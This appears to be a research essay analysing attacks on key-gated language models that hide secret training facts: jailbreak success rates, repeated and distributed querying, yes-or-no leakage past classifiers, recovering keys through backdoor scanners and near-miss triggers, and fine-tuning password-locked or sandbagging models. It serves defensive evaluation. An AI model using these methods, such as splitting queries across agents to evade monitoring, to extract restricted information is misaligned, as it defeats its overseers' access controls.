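In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covered two years of research on more than 30 leading systems. The institute had found a universal jailbreak (one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests) for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But jailbreaking had become harder. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method that worked on biological misuse requests for one model, but more than seven hours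 and a new method for another model released six months later.

The institute links this improvement to extra layers of defence. Besides training the model to refuse, some companies now use separate models, called classifiers, to monitor conversations and block dangerous content. They also put more work into finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly. In February 2026, however, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

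Some newer models have held up better in at least one test, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by the research non-profit FAR.AI. Its software combined known jailbreak techniques in many ways and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would likely have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. It did find universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated cost of less than $300 per model.

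A defender of gated models can fairly reply that a laboratory doesn't have to rely on a learned refusal alone. It could put classifiers around its gated model too, which might make an attack take enough time and effort to be noticed.

This would help, but probably less than the figures for biological misuse suggest, because protection varies greatly by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a presentation of UK AISI's results, Davies (2025) reports that a jailbreak took about five hours of work for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute suggests that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to defend. A secret training method is probably harder to defend, because uncleared agents have good reasons to ask about data mixes all day, and a classifier strict enough to stop every question near the 40 facts would also stop a lot of ordinary work.

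An attacker who wants 40 facts doesn't need a universal jailbreak either. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 within days of its release because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. According to the security company F5 (2026), researchers at Amazon had got the model to point out a few already known software flaws, and once to produce code demonstrating an attack on one of them. FAR.AI's definition would exclude a jailbreak this narrow, but an agent looking for the secret method would need only a narrow jailbreak on the right subject.

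### Five hundred tries

A low success rate gives little protection against a program that can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 0.5% per try, the rate for the continuation attack on sudoLLM with GPT-4o, 500 tries give 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. An agent that made 500 tries at each of the 40 facts would send 20,000 prompts and could expect to get about 37 of them. The same formula shows how many tries the other defences would withstand:

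| Defence and attack | Success per try | Tries for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| sudoLLM on GPT-4o, continuation attack (Saha and colleagues) | 0.5% | 460 |
| PERMIT on Llama 3.1 8B, orders to ignore the rules (Sun and colleagues) | 1.0% | 230 |
| AAAC on Llama 3 8B, pretending to have another role (Zhang and colleagues) | 9.3% | 24 |
| Role label after extra training, false claims of authority (Almheiri and colleagues) | 13% | 17 |
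| sudoLLM on GPT-4.1-mini, continuation attack with 100 words (Saha and colleagues) | 23.3% | 9 |

The tests differ too much for the table to rank the designs. But a program would keep trying after 460 attempts, when a person might give up.

Real tries aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. The 0.5% is an average over many questions. Suppose one question in 200 succeeds every time and the other 199 never do. The average is still 0.5%, but asking a randomly chosen question 500 times has a 0.5% chance of success instead of 92%. More generally, P rises more slowly as p increases, so any variation in p between questions makes repeated tries less likely to succeed than the formula implies.

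Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn from their failures. FAR.AI's main figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert who could see what worked and improve on it found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Simply repeating an attack also worked well on older models. In 2024 tests described in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, four models gave harmful answers 90% to 100% of the time when researchers made the same attacks five times in a row.

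The best defense is to watch for repetition. Five hundred refusals to one agent on one subject should stand out in a log, and the laboratory could cut the agent off long before it finished. But the laboratory would have to count attempts across all its agents, because a hundred agents that shared what they found would need to make only five tries each.

### Secrets that fit into a few yes-or-no answers

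Useful help with a biological weapon takes pages of accurate instructions, and a jailbreak has to keep working through all of them. The laboratory's facts are much shorter. If the secret share of web text is a whole-number percentage, it has 101 possible values. A yes-or-no question, such as whether the share is above 50%, rules out about half of them, and seven such answers are enough to find the figure, because 2⁷ is 128. If each of the 40 facts took seven answers, an attacker would need 280 answers to learn them all.

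The answers don't have to be reliable. Suppose the gated model answers a question of this kind correctly 60% of the time, where a model that had never learned the fact would do no better than chance. An agent could ask each question 101 times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 98% of the time. Seven questions would take 707 prompts, and the chance that all seven majority answers were right would be 87%. This works only if the errors are random. If the model gave the same wrong answer each time, it would mislead the agent, though rewording the question might expose the error.

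Classifiers have trouble with this kind of leak. A filter that searches replies for the secret figure won't find it in a reply of "yes". The model can also give the figure away by rejecting wrong guesses but declining to comment on the right one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AAAC checks one exchange at a time and doesn't track information that builds up over a conversation. The laboratory could forbid all yes-or-no questions about training methods, but its uncleared agents ask such questions in their normal work.

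## Guessing, recovering and leaking the key

An attacker who has the key doesn't need a jailbreak. The gated model will answer questions about the 40 facts as fully as it does for the cleared team, and the attacker's queries will look like ordinary cleared use in the log. The attacker might guess the key, work it out from the model, or find a copy left in a file.

### Blind guessing

SudoLM's key is ten tokens picked at random. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the number of possible keys is:

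32,000¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁴⁵ ≈ 2¹⁵⁰

This makes it a 150-bit key. An attacker who could test a billion keys a second would need more than 10²⁸ years to try half the possible keys, and no language model processes a billion prompts a second. Llama 3's vocabulary is about four times as large, which adds another 20 bits.

Liu and colleagues tested guessing with ten wrong keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens), drawing the tokens at random as they had for the real key. They put these keys in front of privileged questions, and all three models refused every time in both the medical and the TOFU experiments. They concluded that SudoLM "strictly requires an exact key match".

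The test can't support that conclusion, because its wrong keys probably contained none of the real key's tokens. The 30 keys contain 350 tokens in total. With Llama 2's vocabulary, each token has a 10 in 32,000 chance of being one of the ten in the real key, so the chance that at least one of the 350 matched is about 10%. The test shows that random gibberish doesn't open the gate, but not what would happen if an attacker had three or nine of the ten tokens.

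### Near misses

A login system accepts a password only if it matches exactly. It normally stores a hash, a scrambled version of the password that nobody can feasibly unscramble. Changing one character of the password changes the whole hash, so someone with nine of ten characters right gets the same rejection as someone with none right.

A gated model doesn't make this comparison. It is trained to answer questions that come with the whole key and to refuse the same questions with no key. It can lower the loss by detecting anything that separates the two groups, whether that is the full sequence of ten tokens or the third token alone. The training data that Liu and colleagues describe includes no almost-right keys, so responding to only part of the key doesn't increase the loss.

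Experiments on other backdoored models suggest that this happens often. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a prompt contained a five-token trigger, then tested random subsets of those tokens. In the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, a single trigger token produced the phrase about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often produced it with three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so a developer would have to test each model.

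In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested fragments of triggers that made Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The whole triggers worked on 38% to 70% of 50 prompts, and the fragments on 6% to 70%. In Llama 2, the last four letters of the trigger "BadMagic" worked on 52% of prompts, compared with 70% for the whole word. Moving the trigger within the prompt usually made only a moderate difference.

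Some of these successes may come from a general weakening of the model's refusals. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, trained a few hundred backdoored models and found them significantly easier to jailbreak by ordinary means. They then tried 12,000 random tokens from each model's vocabulary, along with a list of likely triggers. Many tokens that nobody had planted also got past the refusals, and in Qwen3 4B the planted trigger ranked only around the middle. An attacker can use any string that works, so the size of the key space matters less than it seems.

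If part of a ten-token key were enough, guessing would become much easier. The figures below assume a vocabulary of 32,000 and correct tokens in their original order:

| Correct tokens needed | Random tries needed, on average |
|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | 3,200 |
| Any two | 23 million |
| Any three | 270 billion |
| All ten | 1.1 × 10⁴⁵ |

An automated prompter could easily make 3,200 tries, and a thousand agents working together could make 23 million. If each correct token makes a refusal slightly less likely, even when the gate stays shut, the attacker could find the key more quickly by working out one token at a time. With ten positions and 32,000 candidates for each, the attacker would have 320,000 candidates to test, although each test might take many prompts if the change in probability were small. Liu and colleagues measured only whether the models refused, so their results can't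 rule this out.

The developer can train the model to refuse keys that are nearly correct. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker planting a backdoor could use further training to make it respond only to the exact trigger, and a developer could do the same for its key. The developer would add examples with one, two or more wrong tokens and mark refusal as the preferred answer. About 320,000 keys differ from the correct one in a single token, so training could cover only a sample of the nearly correct keys. This training would probably make the gate much stricter, but the developer would still have to test how strict.

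### Recovering the key from memorised examples

Language models memorise some of their training data, and the key appears in a lot of SudoLM's training data. It accompanied about 5,900 medical questions in training, and 400 questions in the TOFU experiment.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, used memorisation to build a scanner for people who download a model and want to know whether somebody has planted a backdoor in it. The scanner has no prior knowledge of the trigger or what it does. It works in four steps:

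1. It starts the model at the point where a user's message would normally begin and lets the model write the message itself. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses tokens.
2. It looks for strings that recur across the 510 outputs, using a method that biologists apply to DNA sequences.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and scores their effect on the model. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from normal, while the model pays unusually little attention to the trigger when processing the rest of the prompt.
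4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In three of the five failures, step 3 favoured pieces of the hostile phrase over the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the set of recurring strings. The scanner also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, a more varied behaviour.

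The first step alone would be very useful to an attacker, because 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the original trigger, depending on the model and the task. An attacker who knew that a gate existed could skip the scoring, try each recurring string as a key, and see whether the model answered a question about data mixes. SudoLM's key might be easy to spot by eye, since it's a jumble of fragments from several languages.

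A real key may leak less. SudoLM's loss scores the answer given the key and the question, so it never rewards the model for producing the key. The key also unlocks thousands of different answers, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on triggers with a single fixed response. It may also miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion weights, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model as free of backdoors.

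In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained several backdoors into Qwen2.5 7B, one of which made it quote Voldemort when a user showed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. When they tried the Microsoft scanner on one of their backdoors, they found only weak evidence of memorisation, although their own detection method could amplify it. Their triggers depended on the tone or content of a message rather than a fixed string, so the model had no exact wording to memorise. Triggered examples also made up only about 5% of the training data, compared with half in the Microsoft experiments, and the training included near misses.

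SudoLM resembles the Microsoft models more closely in this respect, because its key is one fixed string that appears in many examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test a gated model, though, so how often SudoLM would leak its key is unknown. The laboratory could find out with little effort by running the first step on its own model and searching the outputs for the key.

### What an attacker can do with the weights

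The full scanner needs the model's files because step 3 reads the model's internal numbers. The first step needs only outputs, but the attacker must control the exact text the model receives. A chat service usually wraps a user's words in its own formatting, which would interfere with that control. An agent that runs its own experiments on the laboratory's models may not have this restriction.

Someone with the weights can also search for a trigger mathematically, although this works less well than one might expect. Hughes and colleagues assumed that the searcher knew what the trigger did but not what it was. A standard method, which uses the model's gradients to improve a string of tokens step by step, found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A second method also measured how sharply each token disrupted the weights responsible for refusing, and it recovered the trigger 42%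 of the time. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. These triggers are more like a role signal than a key. The search succeeded on toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

An attacker who can fine-tune the model might be able to train it to output its trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers during training, to teach a backdoored model to identify and report the trigger behind its unwanted behaviour. The method is meant as a defence, but it could in principle expose a key.

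A weight-holder may not need the key. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with triggers that make them continue an English text in French or German. They broke the models' activations down into separate features and looked for those that responded to the trigger. Switching on one such feature in an 8-billion-weight model made it continue up to 95% of English prompts in French without the trigger. The highest rate for German in the same setting was 7%, possibly because the model had seen little German in training. Many features that detected the trigger reliably had no effect when switched on, so finding one that works takes some searching. Changing language is also simpler than releasing a hidden fact. But a gated model must represent the presence of the key somewhere, and a weight-holder could try to set that signal directly.

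| Attack | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong keys (Liu and colleagues) | Prompts | None of 30 keys worked |
| Fragments of the trigger (Li, Han and colleagues) | Prompts and part of the trigger | Worked on 6% to 70% of prompts |
| Leaking memorised examples (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Outputs, with control of the exact input text | 42% to 95% of outputs contained the trigger |
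| Full scanner, fixed-output backdoors (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights | Working trigger found in 36 of 41 models |
| Gradient search (Hughes and colleagues) | Weights | Planted trigger found 0% of the time |
| Search with sensitivity measure (Hughes and colleagues) | Weights | Planted trigger found 42% of the time |
| Switching on a feature (Antoun and colleagues) | Weights | Up to 95% of untriggered prompts switched to French |

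### Ordinary leaks

Passwords leak through carelessness more often than through mathematical attacks, and a key in the prompt is easier to leak than a password. A login system can discard a password after checking it, but the gated model has to receive the key in plain text with every cleared request. The key may therefore end up in request logs, saved conversations, error reports and the working notes of cleared agents. An uncleared agent debugging the logging system could accidentally see it. If the laboratory trains a model on these logs, that model may also memorise the key.

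Because a near miss can open the gate, leaking part of the key is dangerous too. Software often hides most of a secret but shows the last few characters so that staff can tell which secret it is. This does little harm with a long password, but a few tokens of a learned key might be enough to open the gate.

A shared key also gets riskier as more people and agents use it. Suppose 20 holders each have a 2% chance of leaking the key in a given year, independently. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Because every copy is the same, nobody can tell from the log whose copy leaked. Liu and colleagues warn that a leaked key could lead to misuse of the privileged knowledge and call for strict policies and secure key management, but don't propose a particular system.

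The simplest protection is to keep the key away from users and have the login software add it to cleared requests, as it would a role signal. The laboratory could then withdraw one person's access without changing the model. It could also scan logs and outgoing messages for the key, which is easy because the string is unlikely to occur by chance. The scan would miss a key that an agent had encoded or split up, though. Anyone who recovered the key from the model could still paste it into a prompt, so the software would need to block it in users' messages, and an exact match wouldn't catch close variants.

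### Changing the key

After a leak, an administrator can change a password in seconds, and the old one stops working immediately. Changing SudoLM's key takes more training.

Simply continuing to train the current model may not fully remove the old key. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Hubinger and others, who found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors and that one kind made them harder to detect. But the people doing that training were meant not to know the trigger, whereas the laboratory knows its old key and can train directly against it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites a specialised method that improved removal even when the trigger was unknown. The greater worry is that fragments of the old key might keep working after the full key had stopped.

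A safer method is to keep a copy of the model from before it learned any key and retrain the gate from there, so that the new model would have no trace of the old key. This costs far less than pretraining, but the laboratory has to repeat all its tests of the gate and replace the model wherever it runs. Retraining also can't help against someone who has already taken a copy of the old weights, because the leaked key still unlocks that copy.

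### Keys that nobody can feasibly find

A defender of keys can reply that most of these problems come from training the model to recognise a fixed string. Cryptographers have designed backdoors whose triggers an attacker can't find even with a full copy of the weights.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a dishonest company that trains a loan-approval model for a bank and secretly keeps the ability to change any decision. One of their designs uses a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others. The model treats each input as a message m with a possible signature σ, and runs a check alongside its normal work:

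output = the hidden behaviour if σ is a valid signature of m, and the normal output otherwise.

In the laboratory's case, m would be the question and σ would come from the login software. The model would contain only the public key, so it would have no secret key to memorise. An almost-right signature would fail. A signature copied from a log would work only for the question it came with, and the attacker could probably read the answer in the same log. The check can be fairly small. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a four-layer neural network can perform it for some signature schemes, and *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a signature check that runs alongside an image classifier and overrides its output.

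Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no one without the secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original behave differently. This holds even for someone who can read all the weights. The proof gives a much stronger guarantee than any experiment with wrong keys could.

But the guarantee protects the facts only as well as the original model does. If the laboratory added a signature check to a model that knew the 40 facts and had learned to refuse, a jailbreak could still get the facts out without a signature. This wouldn't contradict the proof, because the same jailbreak would have worked on the original model. To protect the facts, the original must never have learned them, and they must sit in a separate part of the network that only a valid signature can switch on. Uncleared users would then in effect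 be using a separate variant, with an access check inside the network that ordinary software could perform outside it.

The proof also covers attackers who search for inputs, but someone who holds the weights can change the model instead. As *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out, the signature check is easy to find by inspecting the weights, and someone who found it could alter it to accept everything. Fine-tuning is less of a threat to the check. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any neural network into one of similar size that behaves identically and doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method. But the laboratory couldn't update such a network by ordinary training either, and anyone with the weights could still edit them by hand.

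In a second design by Goldwasser and colleagues, even someone with the weights and the training data can't feasibly detect the backdoor. However, its trigger is a fixed change to the input, so anyone who sees one triggered input can make others, which brings back the problem of the shared key. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the proof covers only single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution, which excludes pretrained models. Among later papers, *Backdoor Channels* extends the idea to pretrained image classifiers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no algorithm can detect, however long it runs.

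The laboratory needs to stop people from opening its gate, but it doesn't need to hide that the gate exists. The closest match is a 2024 design by Draguns and others, which builds cryptographic functions into a language model's weights. According to *Backdoor Channels*, no attacker with realistic computing power can bring out the hidden behaviour, even with the weights, although the backdoor isn't fully undetectable. The design would suit the laboratory if it worked for knowledge.

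It is unclear how well a model could keep the 40 facts from someone who holds its weights. It would have to store them in a form that is unreadable without the key, much like an encrypted file. But then it couldn't have learned to combine them with everything else it knows, which was a main reason for training on them. Another approach, indistinguishability obfuscation, scrambles the workings of the whole model while preserving what it computes, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes this as still impractical. A more practical way to try to protect knowledge the model has learned is to have the key rearrange the weights.

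## What light fine-tuning recovers from a gated model

Most of the attacks described so far don't change the model's weights, but fine-tuning does. If a little extra training makes the gated model answer without its key, it no longer matters how long the key is or how well the model resists clever prompts.

The founding experiment on this question came from safety testing. A developer who checks a model for dangerous abilities wants to know whether fine-tuning will bring out an ability that the model has but doesn't show. To test this, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. These models solve problems well when the prompt contains a password and imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't.

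### Locking and unlocking a skill

The training set for a password-locked model has two parts:

D = {(x, y) : y ∼ W(x)} ∪ {(p + x + p, y) : y ∼ S(x)}

- x is a problem, such as a request for a program. Both parts draw on the same collection of problems.
- p is the password, which goes before and after the problem.
- W(x) and S(x) are the answers that a weak and a strong model give to x.
- y is the answer that the model learns to write.

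SudoLM refuses when the key is missing, whereas a password-locked model gives a poor answer that looks like an honest attempt, so a user may not realise that anything is locked. The password was an ordinary English sentence. To stop the model from reacting to just any extra sentence, the researchers put a wrong password into 80% of the prompts in the first part.

They locked models on four realistic tasks:

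| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B |
| Explaining the error in a faulty program | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B |
| MMLU, the multiple-choice exam | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B |

The researchers then tried to unlock each model without the password. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations, which are problems paired with good answers, and measured how many new problems it solved. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for programming and mathematics.

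On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, needed a few hundred. The researchers suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

The locked model can already do the mathematics, which no model could learn from one worked solution. Training only has to change which of its two behaviours it shows when the password is missing.

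Unlocking also spread from one subject to another. After training on 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, a model did as well on the rest as it did after training on demonstrations that covered everything. When the researchers locked one model on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of either skill helped to unlock the other. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password, although the results on MMLU varied by subject. So if a laboratory protects two secret projects with two keys in one model, somebody cleared for one project might be able to use what they know to unlock the other.

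Fine-tuning worked least well on the task of explaining programming errors. Training on reference explanations helped quickly, but performance stayed well below the level with the password, probably because the model couldn't imitate those explanations well. The gap almost closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked model had learned from. Poor demonstrations also limited recovery on the other tasks. Training on answers from Llama 7B, which were often wrong, made the locked models better than Llama 7B itself but didn't restore their full ability, however many answers the researchers used.

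An attacker who can recognise a good answer but not write one can use reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the researchers had the locked model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and explaining errors. It failed on mathematics when the model had learned to imitate Pythia 1B, because Pythia 1B is so bad at mathematics that there were hardly any right answers to reward.

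All these locks were added by fine-tuning a finished model, which may change it only shallowly. To check this, the researchers trained tiny models with 18 million weights to apply chains of simple functions to numbers, and locked some of them from the start of training. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the researchers eventually unlocked all of them.

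Later work confirms the main result on newer models. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on multiple-choice science questions. Fine-tuning restored 90% to 103% of the difference between performance with and without the password. (Above 100%, the unlocked model did slightly better than the locked one did with its password.)

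### The attacker doesn't know the answer

A defender of gated models can object that these experiments test skills. Anyone who can program can write a good program as a demonstration, but an uncleared agent can't demonstrate the secret data mix, because it's still trying to find out what the mix is.

Reinforcement learning doesn't easily solve this problem, because whoever grades the answers must be able to tell which are right. An agent could test a proposed data mix by training a model on it and measuring the model's performance. But the method with 50 rounds took 32,000 graded answers, and if every grade required a training run, searching for a good data mix without the gated model would take far less compute.

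An attacker may know some of the secrets, though, and could train on those to get at the rest. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested this on models that had gone through unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge. They wanted to know whether the knowledge was really gone. By their definition, an unlearning method U has removed the answer Y to a question from the weights θ if

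I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the weights after unlearning mustn't depend on what the answer was. This is close to the strict standard for keeping a secret from uncleared users, but it applies to the weights instead of the outputs.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack:

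1. They took facts that Llama 3 8B knew and divided them into five groups of 157.
2. They applied unlearning to all five groups.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the correct answers for four of the groups, 628 facts in total.
4. They tested it on the fifth group, which the fine-tuning had left out.

They measured success with a recovery rate:

R = (accuracy of the unlearned model on the fifth group) / (accuracy of the original model on the fifth group),

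with both accuracies taken after the same fine-tuning. For three unlearning methods and three sets of facts learned in pretraining, R was at least 88%. The sets covered dates of historical events, general exam questions and hazardous subjects.

The test depends on the facts being independent. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. If training on the first fact makes the model answer the second correctly, the second answer must already have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger checked this with invented people and random birth years. They took a model that had never seen these people and trained it on four groups of birth years. It then got at most 31.2% right on the fifth group, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

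Training a model on some of the facts that a developer hid can undo the hiding for all the facts hidden in the same way, so an attacker doesn't need to know the fact they want. This removes much of the difference between recovering secrets and recovering skills. An uncleared agent might get a few of the laboratory's 40 facts by repeated prompting, find some in a log, or work some out from published research.

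The attacker still needs to know a lot beforehand. Deeb and Roger trained on four fifths of the hidden facts, so in the laboratory's case an attacker would need to know 32 of the 40 to recover the other eight. Greenblatt and Roger's long-answer tasks suggest that far fewer might be enough, but their MMLU result suggests the opposite for short answers. Deeb and Roger's test also used multiple-choice questions, so a real attacker would need a list of options that included the right one. Inventing such a list is easy for a percentage but harder for a fact such as which variation on the method failed.

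The attacker also needs to know whether the training has worked, since the model may be making up figures. An attacker that knew ten facts could train on eight and test the model on the other two.

### Facts taught late

A laboratory might add its 40 facts by fine-tuning a finished model, as Liu and colleagues did with TOFU's invented authors. Deeb and Roger got different results for knowledge added this way. They fine-tuned a model on the random birthdays and then applied unlearning. The attack still worked well against one unlearning method, but the recovery rate was below 35% for the other two. A model that never learned the birthdays would score about the same, if the original model knew nearly all of them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse.

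This helps a laboratory that wants to remove facts it taught a model late in training, but it probably doesn't help with a gated model, which has to keep the facts.

Another experiment by Deeb and Roger comes closer to a gate. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers, which kept everything they had learned, and trained only the second half to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. The model then got 35% of the hidden birthdays right and 82% of the others.

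After fine-tuning on some of the hidden birthdays, the model got 83% right on hidden birthdays left out of the fine-tuning, so the hiding had stopped working. Unlocking the model took fewer attempts than creating it. The boundary between hidden and unhidden birthdays was as fine as the one between TOFU's privileged and public authors.

The attack could fail if a model hid each fact in a different place, because recovering one fact would leave the others hidden. Deeb and Roger raise this possibility themselves. A developer could try to train such a gate, but ordinary gate training uses the same key and the same few refusals for every fact, which makes the model more likely to hide them all through a shared mechanism.

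### Hardened locks

Greenblatt and Roger made no special effort to strengthen their locks, so a stronger lock might withstand fine-tuning. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and others added circuit-breaking to password-locked models. While an ordinary lock trains only the words of the answer, circuit-breaking also trains the model's activations to move away from those needed for a good answer when the password is missing.

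Le and colleagues built their own password-locked model with circuit-breaking added. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of its hidden performance, compared with nearly all of it in models with only a password lock. With the password, the model scored within 4 percentage points of the original, so the knowledge was intact. But the circuit-breaking was in an adapter, so someone who stole the files could remove it, leaving only the password lock, and then fine-tune as usual. The developer could prevent this by merging the adapter into the main weights before storing them.

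Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tested the locked models that Hofstätter and others had released, which are based on Mistral. The "base" versions had only pretraining, and the "instruct" versions had also learned to follow instructions. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains only an adapter. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions without the password, where guessing would score about 25%:

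| Locked model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Start of an answer supplied | Five solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lock, base | 28.2% | 39.2% | 57.0% | 57.8% |
| Plain lock, instruct | 17.8% | 21.5% | 50.3% | 51.4% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 58.4% | 55.2% | 60.8% | 26.8% |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 29.4% | 34.0% | 25.4% | 28.1% |

Hardening worked fairly well on the instruct model, but on the base model both kinds of fine-tuning got past it, as did supplying the start of an answer, which takes no training. He et al., who designed the Locket system, had rated this kind of lock as robust to jailbreaks but said it makes the model worse at tasks that aren't locked.

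The low scores for fine-tuning on the plain locks seem to contradict the 90% to 103% that Le and colleagues found. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main experiments, and multiple-choice tasks tend to need hundreds. Results also varied widely between runs. Full fine-tuning on the plain base model had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points over five runs, and an attacker can repeat the training and keep the best result.

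A better choice of what to train can also make up for a lack of data. Niyigaba and colleagues compared the locked model's activity with and without the start of an answer. They identified the attention heads, components that carry information between parts of a text, whose links to related heads weakened most while the model's ability was hidden. Training small adjustments to those heads alone raised accuracy to about 52% on both plain locks, and the results hardly varied between runs. On the hardened models, accuracy reached 57.1% and 39.2%.

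He and colleagues harden Locket in a different way. During training, they search for the small change to the model's activations most likely to make it answer a locked question, then train the model to refuse despite that change. The known jailbreaks they tried succeeded less than 5% of the time. But they accept that someone with the weights can undo such locks by fine-tuning, and they designed Locket for customers who can only send prompts. Locket's locks are adapters on a base model that has all the abilities, so someone with the weights could also leave the adapters out.

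### Training a model to resist training

Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for fine-tuning attacks directly. One well-known method, TAR, imitates the attacker while the developer is still training the model. In simplified form, the loss is:

L(θ) = L₁(θ) + λ × (average of L₂(A(θ)) over many attacks A)

L₁ is low when the model does well at ordinary tasks. A(θ) is the weights after fine-tuning θ with attack A, and L₂ is low when that altered model still refuses. λ sets how much resistance counts compared with ability. If the training works, a short attack on the final weights doesn't lead to a helpful answer.

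The weakness is that a developer can include only a sample of possible attacks, and the real attacker may use a different learning rate, more steps or another kind of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a related defence. After searching through enough learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much knowledge as they got by fine-tuning the undefended model. They also point out that TAR's developers had found it vulnerable to methods like LoRA.

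Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. They scored compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1 and, for each pair, kept the setting that produced the most compliance without lowering the model's score on a general exam by more than a tenth.

The most effective attack raised every model's score above 0.74, including those of five versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences. TAR did best of the five, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also cut the model's exam score from about 45% to 18%. Llama 3 70B's larger size did not protect it in a smaller test, where LoRA training with just 64 harmful examples raised its score to 0.93.

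Some defences helped against a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the data harmful. A defence called Booster, which they had adjusted to this attack, reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for the base version of Llama 3 8B. Without these limits, the score was at least 0.82 for every defence in this comparison.

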